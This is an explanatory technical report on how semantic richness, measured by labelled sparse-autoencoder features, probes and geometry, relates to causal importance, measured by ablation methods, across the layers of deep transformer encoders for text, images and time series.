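# Semantic Richness and Causal Importance Across the Layers of Deep Transformer Encoders

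## How a deep encoder builds and passes on features

A transformer encoder is a neural network that takes in a whole input at once, such as a sentence, a photograph or a month of hourly electricity readings, and turns it into vectors (lists of numbers) that another component uses to make a prediction. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017 for machine translation, and encoders are now widely used in text search, image recognition and forecasting. Deep encoders have many layers, or processing stages. Chronos-T5-Large, a forecasting model from Amazon, has 24 encoder layers.

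Researchers who study the inside of deep encoders ask how much of what a layer holds a person can name (its semantic richness) and how much worse the prediction gets when someone interferes with the layer (its causal importance). Features a person can name include that a word is plural or that a series has just jumped to a new level. The semantically richest layers need not be the most causally important.

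### The residual stream

An encoder first cuts its input into pieces: fragments of words, square tiles of an image, single values or short runs of values from a time series. Each piece occupies one position, and each position gets a vector (1,024 numbers long in Chronos-T5-Large). The layers then revise these vectors one after another. Each layer reads the current vectors, computes a correction and adds it on:

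h_l = h_(l-1) + f_l(h_(l-1))

Here h_(l-1) is what layer l receives, f_l is the computation the layer performs, and h_l is what it passes to the next layer. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. Each layer adds to the stream, so after the last layer it equals the starting vector plus everything the layers added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way layers affect one another.

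The correction f_l has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over the other positions, combines their information according to those weights, and adds the result to the position's own vector. In a series of daily sales, attention might bring last Saturday's figures to this Saturday's position. The feed-forward part then passes each position's vector separately through a small network. It can combine the information attention has just added with what was already there, for instance to represent that this Saturday's sales are far below last Saturday's, but it has no access to the vectors at other positions.

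Information that one layer writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components of language models do this, though networks don't necessarily do it. The state of the stream after a layer therefore differs from what that layer contributed. For example, a property present after layer 20 may have been there since layer 3.

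Most recent transformers rescale the input to each part, which leaves the running sum intact. The original BERT, the best-known text encoder, rescales the sum itself after every addition, so its stream is a running sum only if we ignore the repeated rescaling.

### What reads the last encoder layer

In an encoder-only model, a small output network called a prediction head reads the last layer directly. BERT learned by predicting hidden words, and its head turns the final vector at a hidden word's position into a score for every word in the vocabulary. A vision transformer applies the same design to image tiles. Its head usually reads either a special position that represents the whole image or the average over all tiles, and outputs a class such as "tabby cat". MOMENT, from Carnegie Mellon University, is a time-series foundation model, which means it was pretrained on many series for use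 on new ones. Its head converts the final vectors back into values of the series.

Chronos-2, Amazon's later forecasting model, is also encoder-only. As Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025) describe in *Chronos-2*, the future steps enter the encoder together with the history, as patches with a mask that marks their unknown values as missing. Attention along the time axis fills these placeholders with information from the past, and a second kind of attention brings in information from related series. The head then converts the final vectors of the future patches into 21 quantiles for each step, from the 1st percentile to the 99th, in a single pass. According to Luc, Lemonnier and Redko (2026), in *Sustainability of TSFM Deployment and Pretraining*, the model has 12 layers, each with both kinds of attention and a feed-forward part.

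In an encoder-decoder model, a second stack of layers, the decoder, sits between the encoder and the output. T5, a text model from Google, has this architecture, and Chronos-T5 uses it for forecasting. It rescales a series, assigns each value to one of 4,096 bins and handles the bins much as T5 handles words. The encoder processes the history, and the decoder generates the forecast one bin at a time.

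The decoder accesses the history through cross-attention, which works like ordinary attention but connects two stacks. As Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026) describe in *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, the decoder's own state supplies the queries, and the encoder's output supplies the keys and values. The model matches each decoder position's query against the keys and copies over the values in proportion to the match. All decoder layers use the encoder stack's final output.

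The decoder's cross-attention uses only the output of the last encoder layer. Features computed at layer 12 of Chronos-T5-Large can therefore affect the forecast only after the next 12 layers have transformed them. Damage in the middle of the encoder can spread or fade over many layers before it reaches the decoder, whereas damage at the last layer passes directly into cross-attention.

Decoder-only language models, such as the GPT series, have no separate encoder. Attention at each position reads only that position and earlier ones (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026), and the final vectors go to an output step that scores possible next words. Most research on the inside of transformers concerns these models, so this report relies on some of it where nobody has studied encoders. The last layers are hard to compare, however, because in a decoder-only model they come just before the output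 and specialise in predicting the next word. For that reason, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, chose a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4 to look for general features. In Chronos-T5-Large, by contrast, a 24-layer decoder follows the last encoder layer.

### Features, and why single neurons mislead

Researchers usually describe what a layer holds in terms of features. A feature is a direction in the space of possible vectors. It is active on some inputs and may correspond to a property people can name. Suppose "rising trend" has direction d₁ and "weekly cycle" has direction d₂. A position where the trend is strong and the cycle is faint would hold something like 3d₁ + 0.5d₂, plus contributions from other features. The numbers 3 and 0.5 are the features' activations. The idea that networks store properties this way is a well-supported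 assumption. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue for it in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but they concede that a satisfactory definition of "feature" is hard to give.

Some features have their own neuron, a single unit whose value one can read off, but most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* collects observations of this, including a 2020 finding by Geva and colleagues that neurons in a small language model fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. Single coordinates of the residual stream mean even less, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the layers to match, and get a network with identical behaviour and entirely different coordinates.

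Superposition is the leading explanation for the overlap. A space with 1,024 dimensions can hold only 1,024 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can use these extra directions, but doing so causes some interference, where one active feature looks like a faint trace of others. This interference does little harm when features are rare, because two of them seldom occur together.

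Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the networks represented only the two most important. When the features were mostly absent, the networks represented more of them, using directions that were not all perpendicular. The experiment shows that superposition can happen in networks far smaller than any working encoder, but how much of it a given encoder layer contains has to be measured.

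### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, someone has to disentangle them before anyone can count or name them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rewrite a vector from one layer as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary. In a TopK autoencoder the experimenter fixes in advance how few. Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, trained autoencoders of this type on Chronos-T5-Large, with these two equations:

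z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc, k)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector x is the residual stream at one position after the chosen layer. In the first equation, the autoencoder encodes x by subtracting an offset b_dec, multiplying by a matrix W_enc and adding a second offset b_enc, which yields one activation for every dictionary entry. TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. The second equation decodes the result into x̂, an approximation of x. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the autoencoder adds up the directions of the features TopK kept, each weighted by its activation. Mishra's dictionaries had 8,192 entries, eight times the width of the stream, and k was 64.

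In a small example, the dictionary has five features and k = 2. If encoding gives activations of 0.1, 3.2, 0.4, 1.1 and 0, TopK keeps the 3.2 and the 1.1, and the reconstruction is 3.2 times the second direction plus 1.1 times the fourth, plus the offset. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to bring x̂ as close to x as possible, on average, over many examples. The autoencoder learns its features from this training alone, and a person or a program names them afterwards by looking at which inputs make each one fire.

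The gap between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error, and it is never zero in practice. Its size is a limited guide to how much the model is affected, because the missing part may be what the model relies on. Gao and colleagues therefore ran GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature autoencoder in place of the true vectors at one layer. The model's predictions got worse, to the level they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. An older measure, which compares the damage with that of setting the vectors to zero, gives the same autoencoder 98.2%, but zeroing the vectors is so destructive that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

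In experiments on encoders, swapping x̂ for x changes the output even before the experimenter removes any features, so any measurement of one feature's effect has to account for that change. A small reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee sensible features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every vector perfectly by giving each one its own entry, without revealing any structure.

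Some dictionary entries, or features, stop firing during training and never start again. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens (word fragments). Without countermeasures, they found that up to 90% of features were dead. They reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder by initializing the encoding matrix as the transpose of the decoding matrix and by adding a training term that uses dead features to reconstruct the leftover error.

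Mishra also restarted dead features at intervals, but the share of active features still rose with depth, from 4.8% at block 5 to 23.3% at block 11 and 54.0% at block 23, the last block (numbering starts at zero). In a dictionary of 8,192 features, that is about 390 active features at block 5 and roughly 4,400 at block 23. A layer with ten times as many active features has far more to label, and some of the difference in active features may come from how the autoencoder trained rather than from what the layer contains.

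### From naming features to removing them

Ablation is the standard way to test whether part of a network affects its output. The experimenter removes the part, runs the network again and compares the outputs. Removing a conspicuous part can change little, while removing one that is hard to notice can change the output greatly. With a sparse autoencoder, the part can be as small as one feature. The experimenter sets that feature's activation to zero, decodes, puts the altered vector back into the network and measures how far the prediction has moved.

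The layers with the most nameable features may not be the ones where damage harms predictions most. A decent argument for expecting them to match is that training optimizes only for accurate predictions and the residual stream has limited room, so a layer might carry many features only if later computation uses them. But the additive design weakens this argument, because old information stays in the stream by default and keeping it has no drawback until space runs short. Several features may also carry the same information, in which case losing one of them does little harm. And people choose which properties to name, so the whole forecast may depend on a direction that matches no property they have a word for.

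Researchers have to intervene on a layer full of nameable features to test whether it is important. Mishra reported that the last encoder layer of Chronos-T5-Large had by far the most nameable features, but that removing features did the most damage at the middle layer.

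## What it means for a layer to be semantically rich

Mishra compared the layers of Chronos-T5-Large by how many of their features had a name. Other researchers train a simple classifier to test which properties they can read from a layer, or compare how well each layer's vectors work as input for new tasks. People call all of these measures of a layer's richness, but a layer that ranks first on one can rank last on another.

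### Counting features that have labels

Semantic coverage is the share of a layer's SAE features that have a human-readable label:

coverage = L / M

Here L is the number of labelled features and M is the size of the dictionary. To assign the labels, Mishra generated artificial series with known properties, such as a trend or a level shift (a jump to a new level), and correlated each feature's activations with each property. Features that correlated too weakly with every property stayed "unknown".

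Coverage ignores what the labels are. Semantic variety takes them into account. If p_i is the share of labelled features that belong to concept i, then

variety = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

The expression in brackets is the Shannon entropy of the labels, and the exponential converts it into a number of concepts. If K concepts have equal shares of the labels, each p_i is 1/K, the entropy is ln K, and the variety is K. If one concept has all the labels, the variety is 1. Ecologists use the same formula to calculate the effective number of species in a habitat.

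Take three invented layers, each with a dictionary of 1,000 features:

| Layer | Labelled features | Coverage | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600, all for level shifts | 60% | 1.0 |
| B | 80, ten for each of eight concepts | 8% | 8.0 |
| C | 600: 530 for level shifts, ten for each of the other seven concepts | 60% | 1.8 |

Layer A has 7.5 times the coverage of layer B but an eighth of its variety. Layer C shows a weakness in the variety formula, which rewards evenness. Layer C has at least as many features as layer B for each of the eight concepts, and 520 more for level shifts, yet its variety is only 1.8. A better measure of how many concepts a layer covers at all is the number of concepts with, say, ten or more features, which is eight for both B and C.

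The two measures also rank layers differently on real data. In the Chronos-T5-Large encoder, coverage rises from 4.9% at block 5 to 25.8% at block 11 and 59.8% at block 23. The variety of the same labels works out to about 7.8, 4.4 and 7.2 at those blocks, so block 5 has the lowest coverage but the highest variety.

Coverage also depends on M, which includes dead features. The share of features that Mishra labelled at each of the three layers is close to the share that were active there. Nearly every active feature therefore seems to have received a label, so the differences in coverage mostly reflect how many features were active.

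A more basic objection is that labels depend on the list of concepts supplied, which in Mishra's case had ten. A feature that fired only around public holidays would probably stay "unknown", however useful it was to the forecast. Labels also depend on the labelling program. When Mishra refined it to take more account of direction (up or down), the labelled share across all six places studied in the model rose from 15.3% to 17.2%. Some labels may also be wrong. Values are high after an upward level shift, so a feature that simply responds to high values could be labelled "level shift up".

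Some researchers therefore avoid defining features by their labels. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) takes its concepts from the features the autoencoder finds in the data and uses labels only to check them. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, treat SAE features as candidates, some of which the model may use even though they match no word. They also warn that features can differ between training runs or mix several properties, and that one property can be split across several related features. Splitting is a particular problem for coverage and variety, because a concept divided into 50 features counts 50 times.

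### Reading properties with a probe

A probe works from a known property back to the layer. Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, generated series whose properties they had set themselves, for instance trends with known slopes. They ran the series through a frozen model, averaged each layer's vectors over all positions to get a single vector z, and fitted a linear formula to predict the property θ:

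θ̂ = Wz + b

error = average of (θ − θ̂)²

They fitted the formula on 80% of the series and kept 20% for validation. A low error at a layer means the property is linearly readable there. Slopes and frequencies have different units, so their errors must be put on a common scale to be compared. One standard choice is 1 − error / variance of θ, which is 0 for a probe that always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect one. A layer's score is the average over the properties tested.

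Probes and label counts can give different results because a probe may use any direction in the layer, including a combination of many features. In the example, Layer A has labelled features only for level shifts, but a probe might still detect seasonality from the 400 unlabelled features.

The main objection to probes is that the probe may learn the task itself. Every layer computes its vectors from the input, so the input holds at least as much information about any property as a later layer does. A probe with unlimited capacity and training data would therefore do as well on the raw input as on any layer, and we would learn nothing about the layers from it. Linear probes help because they measure how accessible a property is. But some properties are already accessible in the raw input. The usual estimate of a trend's slope, for example, is a weighted sum of the values in the series, so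 a linear probe could recover it without any model. It is therefore worth running the same probe on the raw input for comparison.

Even a linear probe can memorise. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this called a control task. The experimenter gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. These labels have nothing to do with grammar or meaning, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real property minus accuracy on the random labels. If a probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, the 95% is only weak evidence that the layer encodes parts of speech. Pandey and colleagues used linear probes without a control task, and list probes of controlled capacity among the improvements for future work.

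Like labels, probes depend on a list of concepts. Järve and colleagues point out that a linear probe can track only properties that somebody has already annotated. A layer may therefore look semantically poor because nobody has thought to test for what it contains.

### Usefulness for new tasks

An embedding is a single vector that stands for a whole input, usually the average of a layer's vectors over all positions. To measure how useful a layer is as an embedding, researchers freeze the model and feed the vectors from that layer into a set of tasks the model never trained for:

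usefulness of layer l = average over tasks of the score with layer l's embedding

The common test for text is the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). Some of its tasks compare embeddings directly, for instance to rank documents by similarity, and others train a small classifier on them. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) used 32 of its English tasks: ten for classification, nine for rating how similar two sentences are, six for clustering, four for reranking search results and three for deciding whether two texts match.

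This measure needs no list of concepts, but choosing the tasks has the same effect as choosing the concepts. Layer A might well score higher than layer B if all the tasks were about spotting faulty sensors that jump to a new reading, but B could score higher if the tasks covered all eight concepts.

### Geometric measures

Other measures use neither labels nor tasks. They describe the shape of the cloud of points that a layer's vectors form. Effective rank estimates how many directions the cloud spreads along. A common version takes the variance along each of the cloud's main axes, divides by the total to get shares q_i, and computes

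effective rank = exp(−Σ q_i ln q_i)

The original definition of effective rank uses singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of these variances. Effective rank has the same formula as semantic variety, but it counts directions in space, which need not correspond to concepts. For example, random noise spread evenly over 1,000 directions has an effective rank of 1,000 but no meaning.

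Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the cloud. Points along a tightly coiled wire have an intrinsic dimension of one, since distance along the wire is enough to locate them. Their effective rank, however, can be close to three.

Researchers use geometry to predict usefulness. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026) describes effective rank as an existing label-free proxy for model performance. But more spread isn't always better. *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024) measured the entropy of the word vectors within single prompts in Llama 3, a decoder-only model. Higher entropy in the intermediate layers went with lower scores on a general-knowledge test, with a correlation of −0.43.

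How geometry changes with depth also depends on the kind of model. Valeriani and colleagues reported in 2023 that in transformers for proteins and for images, intrinsic dimension rises in the first layers and then falls sharply, and that the representations express meaning best around the end of this first peak. This suggested that geometry could be used to find the richest layer without labels, though later results make the rule less general. Skean and colleagues found that entropy dips strongly in the middle layers of Pythia, a decoder-only model, but stays high throughout BERT. They measured entropy rather than intrinsic dimension, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier one, but it does show that not every encoder has a dip in the middle on every measure.

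Jiang and colleagues measured curvature, or how sharply the main directions of the cloud turn from one layer to the next. In 13 encoder-based embedding models, the sharpest turn came on average 56% of the way through the network, compared with 89% in 12 embedding models built on decoder-only language models. Curvature locates where the representation changes direction but doesn't show which layer contains the most information.

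### Text encoders

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick, 2019) is the classic account of depth in a text encoder. They used probes to locate different kinds of linguistic information in BERT's layers, and found that the order matched the stages of a traditional language-processing system. Parts of speech came first, then sentence structure, and later who did what to whom and which words refer to the same thing. This encouraged the view that a model moves steadily from words to meaning through its layers.

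According to the review in *Enhancing BERTopic with Intermediate Layer Representations* (2025), Ma and colleagues found in 2019 that upper encoder layers generally gave better embeddings, but that middle layers were best for identifying tense and whether a subject or object was singular or plural. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) reports that several studies of BERT and similar encoders found that middle layers often capture linguistic features better than the last ones.

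Skean and colleagues tested the usefulness of every layer in BERT, several decoder-only models and Mamba (a language model that isn't a transformer). On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16% depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle. They show BERT's layer-by-layer scores only in a plot, so its exact improvement isn't available.

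Some intermediate layer does best on nearly every task, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because there are so many intermediate layers. If BERT-base's 12 layers were equally good and differed only by chance, the last layer would come first on about one task in 12, or fewer than three of the 32. The plotted curves are better evidence because each point averages all 32 tasks at a single layer, and intermediate layers still do better than the last.

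The closest printed figures come from the 2024 paper, in which Skean and colleagues tested LLM2Vec, a version of Llama 3 altered so that each position can read the whole text, as in an encoder. LLM2Vec averaged 64.7% at its last layer and 66.8% at its best, compared with 49.8% and 53.3% for Pythia. LLM2Vec is an imperfect stand-in for BERT because it spent most of its training as a decoder-only model.

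Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer can become too specialised in the pretraining task. That makes sense for BERT, whose prediction head uses the last layer's output directly, but less so for encoders followed by a decoder. There is little evidence on those encoders. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews a study of four encoder-decoder text models in which the match with human brain recordings never peaked in the final layer, but a match with brain activity differs from all four measures here.

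Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that the middle layers are best. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, they ran MTEB tasks at every layer of several large models, most of them decoder-only. On classification, retrieval and sentence similarity, scores rose at first, fell or stalled between about 40% and 60% of the way through, and then recovered. They usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the very last. Clustering and reranking showed no such dip. The dip also appeared in KaLM, which uses full attention like an encoder.

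The same study gives evidence against a steady move from words to meaning. Rizwan and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the original word from its vector. The probes did very well in the earliest layers and worst around the middle, then partly recovered before declining again near the end. The layers where the original word was hardest to identify were no better at capturing meaning. These results come mostly from decoder-only models, so they don't overturn Tenney's ordering for BERT, but they do show that a deeper layer isn't necessarily more meaningful.

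The best layer can also vary by model and task. *Superior Molecular Representations from Intermediate Encoder Layers* (2025) covers five pretrained encoders for molecules and 22 tasks on how drugs behave in the body. Intermediate layers often did substantially better than the last layer. Layer 10 of MolFormer set a record on one task, and layer 3 of Uni-Mol set a record on another. But on some tasks, such as predicting whether a substance causes mutations, only two of the five models had an intermediate layer that beat the last.

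### Image encoders

In most image encoders tested this way, the layers get semantically richer up to the end. Skean and colleagues probed every layer of five encoders to see how well it could classify photographs. Accuracy rose steadily towards the last layers in ViT, which was trained on labelled images, and in BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE, which were trained on unlabelled ones. The fifth encoder, AIM, predicts image tiles one after another, much as GPT predicts words, and its accuracy peaked in the middle layers.

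Skean and colleagues conclude from this that the deciding factor is whether a model learns by predicting the next piece of its input. BERT doesn't fit that explanation well, because it learns by filling in hidden words, much as BEiT learns by filling in hidden tiles, but its intermediate layers gave the better embeddings. The choice of test may partly explain the difference, since the image models were tested on one task, classifying photographs, and the text models on 32. *Reading Between the Layers* also cites an exception among image models, Perception Encoder, whose best embeddings come from intermediate layers.

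Late layers of DINOv2 also have more nameable features. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained autoencoders on all 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model, using 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. WordNet, a database of English words, arranges these classes in a tree, so that several kinds of whale sit under "whale". For each feature, Olson and colleagues noted which classes activated it, found the smallest WordNet group that contained them all, and calculated the share of the group's classes that activated the feature. A feature that fired on four of a group's five classes would score 0.8.

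The early layers showed little feature activity. At layer 24, most features responded either to a single class or to a large number of unrelated ones. The number of features that matched a whole group of related classes grew in later layers. At layer 36, 90 features responded to several classes and matched their group perfectly, including features for whales, warships and woodwind instruments.

Olson and colleagues also scored 491,520 random vectors, the same number as the SAE features, which is a control that few studies of labels include. Only 6 of the random vectors matched a group almost perfectly, compared with 479 of the SAE features, so chance doesn't explain the matches. But 479 is only about 0.1% of the features, so this version of richness is based on a very small part of what the autoencoders found. WordNet also groups things by kind, so a feature for striped textures or pictures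 taken at dusk would score badly.

Early layers may contain more features than this result suggests. The autoencoders worked on the one position that represents the whole image, which starts out as the same vector for every photograph and acquires information only as attention brings it in from the tiles. Features for edges and textures could be plentiful at the tile positions, which this study didn't examine.

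### Time-series encoders

Pandey and colleagues probed the forecasting models Chronos and MOMENT for seven concepts. Four are fairly simple: a trend, a level shift, a random walk (a series that drifts by random steps), and a series in which each value depends partly on the one before. The other three are a change in variance partway through, a sum of regular waves, and a wave stretched and squeezed in time.

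In both Chronos and MOMENT, most concepts became readable early, typically by the second layer, and then improved little. Trend slopes, level shifts and the dependence on the previous value were among the easiest to read. Changes in variance and the timing of a change continued to become more readable in deeper layers. This makes sense because detecting a change in variance requires comparing the spread of values across two stretches of the series. The frequencies of the regular and the stretched waves were the hardest to read at any depth. Chronos gave lower errors than MOMENT on every concept.

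Pandey and colleagues present these results as curves, so it is hard to state how much they improve with depth. Their test series were also artificially simple, with only one concept in each. When they combined two concepts in one series and applied the probes they had already trained, the errors grew. A concept that can be read from a layer when it appears alone may be much harder to read in real data, which usually mixes several.

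These probes and Mishra's labels seem to give opposite accounts of Chronos, partly because the models differ in size and partly because the methods measure different things. Pandey and colleagues found that probes could read level shifts by about layer 2 but had difficulty with wave frequencies at every layer. Mishra found few level-shift features at block 5 and many at block 11, and seasonality was the most common label at block 23. The Chronos model in the probing study had about six layers, while Mishra's Chronos-T5-Large has 24. A probe has to recover the exact frequency of a wave, whereas a feature is labeled "seasonality" if it is active when a regular cycle is present. One good direction is enough for a probe to read level shifts at layer 2, and a thousand more such features at a later layer would raise coverage without making level shifts much easier to read.

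## What it means for a layer to be causally important

A layer is causally important if interfering with it changes the model's output. An experimenter can interfere with a layer in two ways. One is to alter the layer state, which is everything in the residual stream just after the layer, including what earlier layers added. The other is to remove the layer contribution, which is only what this layer added.

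Removing a layer can have a very different effect from deleting a feature from the state after that layer. Take a toy network with two layers, whose residual stream holds a single number. The input supplies 2, layer 1 adds 3, layer 2 adds 0.1, and the output is the sum, 5.1. If we remove layer 2, the output falls by 0.1, to 5.0. If we instead keep both layers and delete layer 1's feature from the state after layer 2, the output falls by 3, to 2.1, a drop 30 times as large. The state after layer 2 holds an important feature, but layer 2 only passes it on, so removing layer 2 does little harm.

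Mishra's coverage figures for Chronos-T5-Large describe the semantic richness of layer states, so they should be compared with a causal test that alters features in those same states. Removing a layer tests its contribution instead. To compare removal results with richness, we would need to know which features each layer added, for instance by training an autoencoder on the layer's contribution f_l rather than on the state h_l.

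Experimenters also have to decide how to measure a change in the output. Suppose a model forecasts sales of 100, an ablation moves the forecast to 110, and actual sales are 110. The forecast has moved by 10, so the removed part influenced it, but the error has fallen from 10 to 0. The part can therefore look useful when judged by how far the forecast moved, but harmful when judged by the change in error. Mishra used an error measure, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole predicted distribution with the value that occurred, with lower scores being better.

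### What takes the place of the missing part

A transformer can't run with a part missing, so every ablation replaces what it removes with something else. The main methods differ in what they remove, what they substitute and what the experimenter should compare the result with. In the table, a component can be anything from a single neuron to a layer's entire attention sublayer.

| Method | What it removes | What takes its place | What to compare the output with |
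|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A component's entire output | Zeros | The intact model |
| Mean ablation | The way the output varies between inputs | The component's average output over a reference set | The intact model |
| Resample ablation | The link between the output and this input | The same component's output on another input | The intact model, averaged over several replacements |
| SAE feature ablation | One feature of a layer state | An activation of zero for that feature | The model running on the autoencoder's reconstruction, or the intact model if the reconstruction error is added back |
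| Layer removal | A layer contribution | Nothing, as the stream passes through unchanged | The intact model |
| Attribution patching | Nothing, as it only estimates an effect | A replacement value used in the calculation | Exact replacement, on a sample of components |

A component's output is the sum of its average and its variation around that average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. If an attention component always writes a value between 9 and 11, averaging 10, zero ablation changes the residual stream by about 10 and mean ablation by at most 1. The later layers have only ever run with a value near 10 there, so they may fail without it even if they don't use the variation, which is the only part that carries information about the input.

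*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is also an arbitrary value, since nothing in training makes it neutral. The paper also describes optimal ablation, in which the experimenter searches for the constant replacement that raises the loss least, then measures the loss with the component no longer able to respond to the input.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) shows how far from neutral zero can be. It considers pairs of inputs, one true and one false, and describes setting a unit to a fixed value v as a dose:

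dose = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the unit's values on the two inputs, and Δ is its value on the other input minus its value on the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the value it would have on the other input. If a unit has the value 6 on true inputs and 4 on false ones, then on a true input m is 5 and Δ is −2. Setting the unit to zero is then a dose of −5, which puts it on the "false" side of the midpoint, five times as far from it as a false input would. An experimenter who zeroes the unit to remove the signal therefore reverses and exaggerates it. Mean ablation avoids this only if the average over the reference set is close to the midpoint.

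How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods on units involved in grammar in several language models. The damage from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, where average activations are almost zero. The correlation was 0.541 in GPT-2, where average activations are often far from zero. Anyone who ablates a new encoder can check its average activations first to see whether the choice is likely to matter.

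Resample ablation replaces a component's output with one it actually produces on another input, but the result depends on which input we choose. To test whether a forecasting model uses a component that registers level shifts, we need to take the replacement from a series without a shift. A replacement from a series with the same kind of shift would preserve the relevant information and make the component look unimportant.

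### Wrong content and missing content

A replacement from another input removes the right information and adds wrong information, which can do more damage than removal alone. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) used this difference between removal and replacement to separate two reasons a component might matter. Its content might determine the answer, or later computation might need it to supply something, whatever the content.

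They worked with two decoder-only language models, GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B. For each prompt, the output Y was the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a wrong one. They replaced one component's output with its output on a similar prompt, then separately with zeros, and measured each effect on the same scale:

effect = average of (Y − Y_altered)² / (2 × variance of Y)

contrast = effect of swapping − effect of zeroing

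The contrast is positive when giving a component wrong content is worse than removing it, which means the component carries content, and negative when removing it is worse.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part, for 24 components in total. Zero ablation ranked the first feed-forward part ninth of the 24 on questions of fact, but Guo and colleagues' method ranked it first. Swapping its output was 2.31 times as disruptive as zeroing it. For a prompt about who owns Yahoo! Tech, the swap pushed the correct answer from first place to 95th. The same component had a negative contrast on a different task, working out which of two named people a sentence refers to, so whether a component carries content depends on the task.

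In a separate test, Guo and colleagues kept only the two top-ranked components and zeroed the other 22. The model still got 70.0% of the factual questions right, compared with 57.4% when they chose the two by zero ablation. But all the swaps were at the last position of the prompt, so the method could miss content that a component carries at other positions.

### Damage from unnatural activations

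Later layers learn to handle only the vectors that earlier layers normally produce. An ablation can create a vector unlike any of these, which may disrupt the later layers and make the output worse even if they never used the information the ablation removed.

The contrast between swapping and zeroing doesn't measure this directly. Guo and colleagues use a separate warning sign, an effect greater than 1. Two unrelated prompts differ by an effect of exactly 1 on average, because the average squared difference between two independent values is twice their variance. An ablation with a larger effect has disturbed the output more than replacing the whole prompt would, so they don't interpret it.

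Replacing activations with zeros can overstate their causal importance. Some DINO image encoders have four register tokens, which are extra positions that correspond to no part of the image and that the model uses to store global information. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) overwrote these positions after every layer and tested how well a simple classifier could recognise photographs from the last layer. In the small DINOv3 model, zeros reduced accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%, but average values gave 62.1%, and both random noise with the same mean and variance and register values from other images gave 62.0%. Accuracy therefore depended on having register-like values in those positions, but not on the information they held about the particular image.

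Parodi and colleagues also showed that their replacement method can detect a real dependence. When they put average values in the position that summarises the whole image, accuracy fell to 0.1%, chance level for 1,000 classes. They note that the image's class can be read from individual registers, although the model doesn't appear to depend on the information there. The registers would therefore have scored as semantically rich on a probe. These experiments overwrite positions rather than layers, and cover only tasks with a frozen encoder.

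Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, applied a similar control to individual blocks. Mean ablation of a block adds a certain change to the residual stream, namely the block's average output minus its actual output. They added the same change again with its coordinates shuffled. The shuffled change is exactly as large and enters at the same place, but it no longer has anything to do with what the block computed. They then calculated

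content effect = damage from the real ablation − damage from the shuffled one

The experiments used 50,000 photographs and three image encoders. DeiT-Small and Swin-T use only attention, while MambaVision combines attention with Mamba layers. In the attention-only models, the experiments ablated only the attention part of each layer. This lowered accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points per block in DeiT-Small and 2.1 in Swin-T. The content effect, which is the damage beyond what a change of the same size in the same place would cause, reached 4.2 points in DeiT-Small's most affected block but never exceeded 1.0 in Swin-T. Much of the damage in Swin-T would therefore have occurred whatever the content of the change.

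In MambaVision the average content effect was close to zero, partly because removing any one block lowers accuracy by only 0.11 to 0.34 points on average, depending on model size. As a share of that drop, MambaVision's content effects on accuracy were about as large as Swin-T's.

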